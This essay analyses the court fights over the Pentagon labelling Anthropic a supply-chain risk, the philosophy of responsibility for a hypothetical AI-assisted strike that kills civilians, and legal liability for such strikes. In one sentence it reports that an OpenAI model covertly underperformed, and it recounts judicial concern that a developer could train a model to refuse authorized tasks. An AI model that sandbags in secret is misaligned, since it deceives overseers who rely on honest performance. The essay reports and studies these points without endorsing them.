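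On August 27 Lin rejected this. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier's openly stated position on a contract. The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage, but Lin found no reason to think so. Because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect), its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the legal limits on Hegseth's discretion would have no effect.

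Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped legally required steps. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that there were none, but his letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result.

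More seriously, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Lin held that it had not proved this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years. She also noted that after the government acted, Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4, and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in April.

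Lin's evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur is strong. Her inference that they were punishing speech is plausible but less certain. Hegseth may instead have used the designation to frighten the company into accepting his terms. That would also have misused section 3252, but the target would have been Anthropic's bargaining position, not its opinions. His language and the boycott are more consistent with punishment, and the government eventually conceded that he had no legal authority for the boycott.

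Lin also held that the government should have first given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. The company could then have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models. She struck down the section 3252 designation and the boycott, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

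### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The act defines the risk more broadly. It may come from "any person", not only an adversary, and it includes the possibility that this person will "manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt its use.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Its central finding, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, was that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". This fear does not depend on remote access, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training and could build its objection to a use into each new version.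 Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

The reasoning is better than the Pentagon's initial theory of remote sabotage, because developers do train models to refuse requests. But it applies too broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are true of every supplier's models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had announced which uses it opposed, and a supplier with the same views could avoid suspicion by not disclosing them.

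The phrase "deems contractually authorized" could also cause trouble for other companies. It appears to let the Pentagon's reading of a contract decide whether a supplier is manipulating its product. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards on its classified deployment. If one of them blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, OpenAI might say it was enforcing its contract, while the Pentagon could call the block a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable.

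Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That must be a slip for "did not", since the majority's position was that the definition applied. A dispute about the definition is more fundamental than one about the evidence. Courts usually defer to the Pentagon's estimate of how likely a danger is, but that deference cannot bring an open refusal to permit certain uses within the act if it is not the kind of danger Congress had in mind.

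### Why the two outcomes can coexist

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could the Pentagon act without prior notice? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, on urgent security grounds |
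| Practical result | No government-wide ban or boycott | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The rulings are compatible on the definitions. A supplier that might train its model to refuse certain work could be a "person" who manipulates a product without being an "adversary" who subverts a system. Congress can give the Pentagon a broader power in one law than in another, so a designation can be valid under only one of them.

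The findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same quarrel. The D.C. Circuit judges seem to have viewed the dispute differently from the start. In their April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The government may react to a supplier's refusal but may not punish its criticism. Anthropic refused and criticized at the same time, for the same reasons, so judges can disagree about which provoked the government. Lin also had Trump's order and the boycott before her, and these look more like punishment than a purchasing decision.

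Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings can stand unless a higher court intervenes. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog post on the petition, quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice and the chance to respond that the 2018 act requires. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own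 statements suggest that it was worried about other threats.

Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their warning that "no other court can revisit" the decision. This is broadly right about the 2018 act, because Congress sent challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit alone, although the Supreme Court could still take the case. It is not true of every supply-chain designation, as Lin's ruling shows.

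Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The court does not appear to have acted on the petition by the end of November.

### What the rulings leave open

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon could lawfully use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The former officials complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the surveillance capability or how it could use it legally. This is a problem for the Pentagon because its argument depends on the uses being lawful. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, Anthropic's limit would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and if it is legal, the company's worry about gaps in the law was justified. The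 Pentagon's best reply is that a vague ban also discourages legitimate work that might seem to fall under it, such as the search for the spy's contacts.

It is also unclear whether a supplier that has signed an "all lawful uses" clause may still train its models to refuse some lawful requests, or whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions. Forcing a company to train a new model that does what its staff believe to be wrong would raise harder questions than forcing it to hand over an existing one. One of these is whether the staff would do the work well.

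The judges also did not have to consider whether limits like Anthropic's are wise. So far, these limits seem to have changed who supplies the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon may do. Other companies accepted the clause within months, although OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms a few days after Anthropic's refusal, perhaps partly because of the publicity. A supplier's limit has the most effect when the supplier is hard to replace, which is also when the objection about unelected firms is strongest.

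The limit on autonomous weapons would be easier to justify if it expired once a model had passed tests that the supplier and the military had agreed on. The surveillance limit would be better as a statute, because a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it. Until Congress passes one, a company that objects can refuse to sell, but it cannot stop a competitor from accepting the contract.

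## Moral responsibility when an AI-assisted action does wrong

Whichever company supplies a model, people will sometimes act on its mistakes, and some of those mistakes will be fatal. Afterwards, people usually call for the commander, the company or the government to "own" the outcome. Owning an outcome can mean several things, and a person may own it in one sense but not in another.

### The strike on the warehouse

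In a hypothetical case, a militia kept weapons in a warehouse until it left 18 months ago, and displaced families have lived there since. A language model working from the old records ranks the warehouse third among 40 possible targets. The model's developer had warned in its documentation that the model often fails to detect outdated information. The contractor that connected the model to the military's databases designed a screen that shows each building's rank but not the age of the records. An analyst can find the age by opening the file, but has only three minutes per building and accepts the ranking without looking. The commander reads a one-line summary, "arms depot, high confidence", and approves a strike that kills eleven civilians.

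Asking who is responsible for a death can mean asking who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it, who has to explain it, who deserves blame, or who owes compensation. In ordinary life, the answers often differ. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury and should explain what happened, but does not deserve blame. Parents may owe a neighbour for a window that their son broke while they were at work. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that draws similar distinctions. After a crash there may be nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation, and solving one problem does not solve the others.

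| | How it contributed | Duty to prevent | What it must explain | Does it deserve blame? | Does it owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a model that overlooks old dates | Test the model and warn customers | What it knew about the weakness | Little, if its warning was clear | Perhaps a share |
| Integrator | Left the dates off the screen | Show users what they need to judge a ranking | Why it designed the screen this way | Probably, if it knew the purpose | Probably a share |
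| Analyst | Accepted the ranking | Check what the time allows | What they checked and why | Some, depending on training and workload | No, or very little |
| Commander | Approved the strike | Make sure someone has confirmed the target | Why one line was enough | Probably | Not personally, unless reckless |
| State | Bought the system and set the pace | Train, staff and test properly | The whole sequence, to the families and the public | Yes, if a state can deserve blame | Yes |

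These are moral judgements, and the law may assign responsibility differently. The commander probably deserves more blame than the analyst, because a person who orders a lethal strike should know whether anyone has recently looked at the building, and a commander can ask for more time. Even if everyone in its service acted reasonably, the state owes the families an explanation and compensation, because it chose to fight this way and gained from the speed.

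### The argument that nobody deserves blame

Some philosophers think that a machine can do something terrible for which nobody deserves blame, although someone ought to. They call this a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Users learn what a machine will do from an instruction manual or common knowledge, and this gives them control over it.

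A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed since delivery. Matthias adds that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned the way they can read an ordinary program's code, and that a system which learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors.

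Similar reasoning applied to war appears in Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commander and the machine in turn, and concludes that it would be unfair or meaningless to hold any of them responsible. Together, he and Matthias offer an argument along these lines:

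1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The developers of an autonomous machine lack that control and foresight.
3. So do the people who send it into action.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore, when such a machine does wrong, there may be nobody who deserves blame.

Sparrow adds that in war, someone must be able to take responsibility for the people an army kills, since otherwise we "treat our enemy like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that any war will include accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he argues that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically causes such deaths. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so society will have to adapt its morals and laws to the responsibility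 gap.

### How well the premises hold

The most secure claim is that the machine cannot deserve blame. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a being whose suffering could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine would not qualify merely by making complex battlefield decisions far better than any officer. If a machine did qualify, it would in effect be a soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Danaher mentions the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems might bear responsibility much as organisations do. But the warehouse model cannot pay the families or change its procedures, as an organisation can.

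The claim about developers is weaker. Matthias's best examples are machines that keep learning after delivery, whereas a model such as Claude Gov stays fixed, so the military uses the same model that it tested. Nobody can list everything the model has learned, but Sparrow himself says that developers who disclose a limitation pass responsibility for it to whoever uses the machine. If the developer in the warehouse case had known about the weakness and hidden it, the developer would be negligent. Someone is responsible in both cases, so a responsibility gap would require a flaw that no reasonable amount of testing could have found.

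The main dispute is about commanders. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap have looked for control over the wrong thing. He says a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order and not otherwise. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. Under this definition, the commander does not control whether the drone bombs a particular truck, because in similar situations the drone might have attacked another truck or none. But the commander does control whether anyone in the region is at risk of being bombed.

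Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, so Himmelreich also describes the leader of a mountain rescue team who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader may deserve no blame, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

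Similarly, a commander can foresee that some strikes will hit the wrong buildings without knowing which ones. If tests show that 2% of the buildings a model ranks highly are no longer military, a commander who approves 200 strikes based only on the ranking should expect about four such errors. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it, because a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion. That is true, but surgeons and artillery officers accept responsibility for risks they know only as statistics.

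Sparrow also considers the comparison with artillery. He accepts it for the weapons of his time, but not for future weapons that really choose their own targets, because the commander would then be held responsible for the weapon's choices. He admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. His objection is therefore strongest against machines with aims of their own, and a model that misreads an old record is not acting on such aims. Models may sometimes come closer to doing so, but OpenAI has reported that one of its models covertly underperformed, so an army can hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable.

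Himmelreich's reply does not settle how improbable an outcome can be before a commander stops being responsible for the risk, and almost every order carries some tiny risk of disaster. He also shows mainly that commanders must explain themselves. Whether they deserve blame would depend on whether they were negligent or reckless. Sparrow wants someone who could fairly stand trial for a war crime, but much of what he says the dead and their relatives are owed is an answer from a responsible person. A commander who has to justify taking the risk can give that answer.

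### When the system only advises

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where something that can act but cannot be responsible does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. In the warehouse case, people did the bombing, so any gap concerns only the model's ranking.

The premise that commanders lack control is therefore false for a system that only advises. The strike happened because the commander ordered it, and the warehouse would not have been destroyed without that order, so the commander controlled the particular outcome and not just a risk.

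The premise about foresight still holds, but in a weaker form. The commander did not know about the families, but ignorance can excuse people only if it was reasonable. If a human scout had reported an arms depot, investigators would judge this by asking when the scout had last seen it and whether the commander had checked. The model makes reasonableness harder to judge because it can produce a confidently worded summary without showing that its evidence is out of date, but the commander still has a duty to ask about that evidence.

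Sparrow thinks a version of his problem remains even when people make the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting down the aircraft. The pilot has seconds to act and probably no other source of information, whereas the analyst had three minutes and could open a file. The excuse gets stronger as checking gets harder. If the analyst had had ten seconds per building, most of the responsibility would have moved to whoever set that pace.

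Armies will feel pressure to set it. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. Targeting software has a similar difficulty, since an analyst who investigates all 40 buildings from scratch gains little from the ranking. But reading the dates on 40 files would take much less time, and would have been enough to raise doubts about the warehouse.

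### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even if nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, perhaps someone could accept it voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever autonomous machines do.

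Volunteering would work well for some of the five senses of responsibility. A general who signed such an undertaking would have to explain the warehouse strike to the families, and might have to resign. The general would also have a strong reason to ask how old the system's records were before it went into use. Volunteering also answers part of Sparrow's worry that an army would punish officers unfairly for things they could not control.

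However, signing the undertaking does not make anyone deserve blame. If the general had asked all the right questions and a subordinate had lied about the records, the lie would be the subordinate's fault. The undertaking is also worth little unless the general can refuse to deploy the system, because a general without that power would only be a scapegoat.

### Whether some gaps are tolerable

Danaher thinks society should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important and leaves a moral stain, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. People may pretend the choice was not tragic, take responsibility and suffer for it, or hand the decision to someone else, who suffers instead. A machine could make the decision without suffering, but that benefit disappears if everyone then insists on finding a human to blame.

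The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, he sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by letting a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even if making it could not be, and that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice anyway. His reply is fair to the doctor, but it is less reassuring when the people delegating are powerful and the people harmed have no say, because the powerful can easily use a machine to hide who made the decision. Danaher acknowledges this worry, which other philosophers call agency laundering.

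In any case, his argument does not cover the warehouse strike, because he limits it to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. Nobody weighed the families' lives against a military advantage, because nobody involved knew the families were there. The strike was a factual mistake that a date on a screen might have prevented. The argument would fit better if the militia had still been storing rockets on the ground floor while families slept upstairs. Even then, a commander who felt no burden in approving the strike might approve too many strikes.

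In the more recent *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate repeats disputes about responsibility that predate AI, especially over the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. This helps explain why Himmelreich and Sparrow disagree about similar bombings. A commander can nearly always be held responsible if that mainly means having to give reasons, but if it means being a fair target for resentment, there will be more cases in which nobody is responsible. The families may resent someone either way, and an explanation may help them judge whether their resentment is fair.

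### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that became popular before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that these conditions are met, because that person may lack the information or the options to make a difference. A person also does not have to approve every attack, as long as the conditions are met in other ways.

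Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The system includes its human operators as well as its software. Its output should change if the facts change, so it should indicate that children are at a target if they are there, and not otherwise. Giving the right answer is not enough, because the system may be responding to something irrelevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

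The warehouse ranking fails this test because the model still ranked the building third after families had moved in, just as it would have if the militia had stayed. The model relied on a file that did not show the change. The operators could have restored tracking by checking the date and asking for a new photograph, but the analyst's schedule and the contractor's screen both discouraged that.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

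In the warehouse case, engineers at the developer knew that the model overlooked old dates, but they regarded targeting as the customer's responsibility and could not see that anyone was using the model for it. The commander accepted responsibility for the strike but took "high confidence" to mean that someone had recently confirmed the target. Neither the engineers nor the commander had both kinds of understanding, and if nobody else did, tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same combination, in which programmers know a machine's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the machine, and they conclude that this is a responsibility gap.

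Their own example of the driver shows that their conclusion needs a qualification. The commander may have misunderstood the phrase "high confidence" because an official had cut the training course from three days to an hour, despite a warning that commanders would misread the summaries. That official would then bear much of the blame for the strike, even without understanding the model or having heard of the warehouse. A failure of tracing therefore shows that the arrangement was dangerous, but some of the people who arranged it may still be to blame.

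Himmelreich would say that the commander controlled the bombing, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the system was outside meaningful human control. Both can be right, because Himmelreich's definition identifies a person who has to answer for the decision, while the second account identifies what designers and trainers should have fixed beforehand. Meeting the second account's two conditions does not guarantee that people use the system well. A commander who knowingly chose an inaccurate weapon for an unlawful attack would satisfy both and still be plainly guilty.

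### The moral crumple zone

Blame after an accident may also fall too heavily on one person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

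In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. The operators had made the accident worse, and newspapers soon attributed it to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage.

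The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The official report listed the crew's responses among the causes, along with poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and inadequate training, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

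Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. She chose a few famous accidents, so her evidence shows that misplaced blame occurs and how, but not how often. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that the machine was malfunctioning had also been patients' reports of pain.

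A strike on civilians would probably resemble Three Mile Island more than the Therac-25, because the news would spread within hours, long before a proper inquiry, and because the analyst had a file that would have revealed the problem. Secrecy would make matters worse, because the software's log would record who accepted the ranking and when, while the contractor's design meetings and the decision to allow two hours for 40 buildings might stay classified for years.

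A fairer inquiry would ask what each party could have changed. The analyst could have prevented this strike by opening one file. By putting the date beside every building on the list, the contractor could also have protected people in cases this analyst never handled. The analyst may still deserve some blame, but disciplining the analyst without changing the screen would do little to protect the next family.

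### The problem of many hands

Even a thorough inquiry may find no main culprit. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" as a barrier to accountability for computer systems. As Elish recounts, Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, where so many people were involved, from programmers to executives, that the responsibility of key individuals was obscured. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex.

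The problem of many hands differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. Their gap depends on a machine that people cannot adequately control, whereas the problem of many hands can arise in an organisation that uses only paper. The two need different remedies. Better testing and simpler software might reduce uncertainty about a machine, but they would not show which of six offices was supposed to keep the records current.

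Suppose investigators find that the contractor, the analyst, the commander and the official in charge of training each made a mistake, and that the strike would not have happened if any one of them had avoided their mistake. One person's mistake does not reduce the blame another deserves, so the blame should not be split into quarters. The commander's failure to ask about the evidence, for example, was just as serious whether or not the contractor had also been careless. Compensation can be divided, because the families' losses do not grow with the number of people at fault. The state can pay the families in full and then try to recover part of the money from the contractor.

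Sometimes every individual mistake is minor. The designer left out the date to save space on a crowded screen, the analyst skipped one file in 40, and the commander trusted a summary that had been right a hundred times. It would be hard to say that any of them deserves severe blame for 11 deaths. Blaming the state may not fully make up for this, because philosophers disagree about whether a group can deserve blame apart from its members. This is the closest the case comes to a real responsibility gap, and the gap would be almost the same if clerks had compiled the ranking by hand.

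AI can still make the problem worse, because it adds a developer and an integrator to the chain and lets everyone in it assume that someone else, or the model, has checked the facts. The best remedy is to assign specific duties in advance. If one named officer had been required to confirm that the record for each building was less than 30 days old, the warehouse would probably have been taken off the list. If it had stayed on, the families would at least know which officer to ask.

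## Legal liability of states, commanders, operators and suppliers

The families of the eleven people who died in the warehouse could seek redress from the state, press for the prosecution of whoever approved the strike, or sue the companies that supplied the software. Each route has different legal conditions, so the same facts may be enough for one but not another.

### The state that carried out the strike

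Attributing the strike to the state is easy. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a warring state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated the general rule that the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their instructions. Neither rule has an exception for particular tools, so the state could not escape responsibility by blaming the model's ranking.

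The families would also have to show that the strike broke the law of war, which allows some attacks that kill civilians but requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. The state might argue that the analyst had no time to check the age of the records, but because the state set that pace, this defense would work only if waiting had been dangerous. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake clears the state as well as the soldier.

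The main obstacle to getting compensation from a state is finding a court that can hear the claim. A state can be legally responsible for a strike even though no court can order it to pay. States are generally immune in one another's courts for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In US courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat.

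### When a mistaken strike is a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies only to human beings, so the court could not try the state or the developer. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or through someone else, and people who order, induce or deliberately assist one. The commander and the analyst contributed to the strike, but whether either committed a crime depends on what they knew and intended.

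Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian buildings. The commander meant to destroy the warehouse but thought it held weapons, and so did not know the fact that would have made the attack criminal. Under article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the mental element, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who honestly believes a bad software summary or a careless scout may therefore have committed no crime under the statute, however careless the belief was.

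Suppose instead that the commander knew that one in five of the model's top-ranked depots had turned out to be inhabited, and approved the strike without checking. This is recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, and judges have disagreed about whether it is enough to convict. In 2007 an ICC chamber in the *Lubanga* case read article 30 as covering a person who accepts the risk of a crime. Another chamber rejected that reading in the *Bemba* case in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in *Lubanga* required "virtual certainty". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The reckless commander would probably be acquitted under the ICC's current approach but might be convicted under the tribunal's.

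The ICC's standard is harder to apply when there are many strikes. If 2% of the buildings on a target list are no longer military, the chance that 200 strikes will hit at least one of those buildings is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The commander would be almost certain that some strike would hit civilians by mistake, but not that any particular strike would. Prosecutors normally charge particular attacks, and a court would hesitate to convict on the overall probability alone, since nearly every long air campaign includes some mistaken strikes.

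Article 28 sets a lower standard for military commanders. They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. In both cases, a subordinate must have committed a crime. The analyst made a mistake and the model cannot commit a crime, so the commander's failure to ask about the records would not be enough for liability under article 28. The article would matter if analysts had knowingly put inhabited buildings on the list and the commander had ignored signs that they were doing so.

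Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute. The ICC claims jurisdiction over Americans for crimes on a member state's territory, which the US government disputes, but that claim would not cover crimes in Iran.

American service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes lesser degrees of fault. Its definition of murder includes killing by an inherently dangerous act that shows wanton disregard for human life. Killing through culpable negligence can be involuntary manslaughter, and simple neglect can be dereliction of duty. An honest mistake is not always a defence to these charges, because prosecutors can argue that the mistake was itself negligent. The analyst in the warehouse case could face a charge of dereliction if the unit's written procedure required analysts to check the date of every record, but the charge would be weak if the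 procedure allowed them to accept the ranking. The code has no general offence of command responsibility, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander with a personal failure.

The Pentagon seldom prosecutes mistaken strikes. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found that personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

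### The government contractor defence

The families could also sue the integrator or the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product. In the United States these claims usually rest on state law, and a company can sometimes defeat them by showing that it built what the federal government ordered.

This defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court case of 1988. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that state law gives way if the supplier meets three conditions:

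1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The supplier of a language model may have trouble meeting the first condition. The US Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that the defence generally does not cover a stock model or a defect that the specifications did not address. An ordinary commercial chatbot bought by an agency is close to a stock model. Claude Gov is more specialised, but a contract for such a model is likely to specify results, such as a test score, and not the billions of numbers inside it. The Court gave a similar example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The defence does not apply because the maker can meet both the contract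 and a state's safety rules.

The integrator might have a stronger defence if the Pentagon had reviewed and approved a detailed design for the target screen that left out the dates. It could then argue that the government had chosen the feature that caused the harm. If the Pentagon had left the layout to the integrator, the defence would probably fail.

A contract that required "minimal refusal rates" could similarly help a developer argue that the government had ordered a model that would not refuse. But a court might find the phrase too vague to count as a specification.

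### The combatant-activities exception

The wartime exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act protects the government, but lower courts extended it to contractors. The closest precedent to the warehouse case is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), which also involved a system that supplied information to people who then decided to fire. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against both.

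The *Hencely* decision of April 22, 2026 greatly narrowed the protection for contractors. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted the bomber and suffered permanent injuries, sued the company. A lower court held that the suit could not proceed because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It reasoned that any such bar covers only conduct that can fairly be considered the military's own, and the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did.

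An integrator that chose on its own to leave the dates off a screen would therefore have a weaker defence than before. A claim challenging the decision to strike would probably still fail, because the military made that decision. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, so it is unclear how much of that ruling still applies to claims about a system's design.

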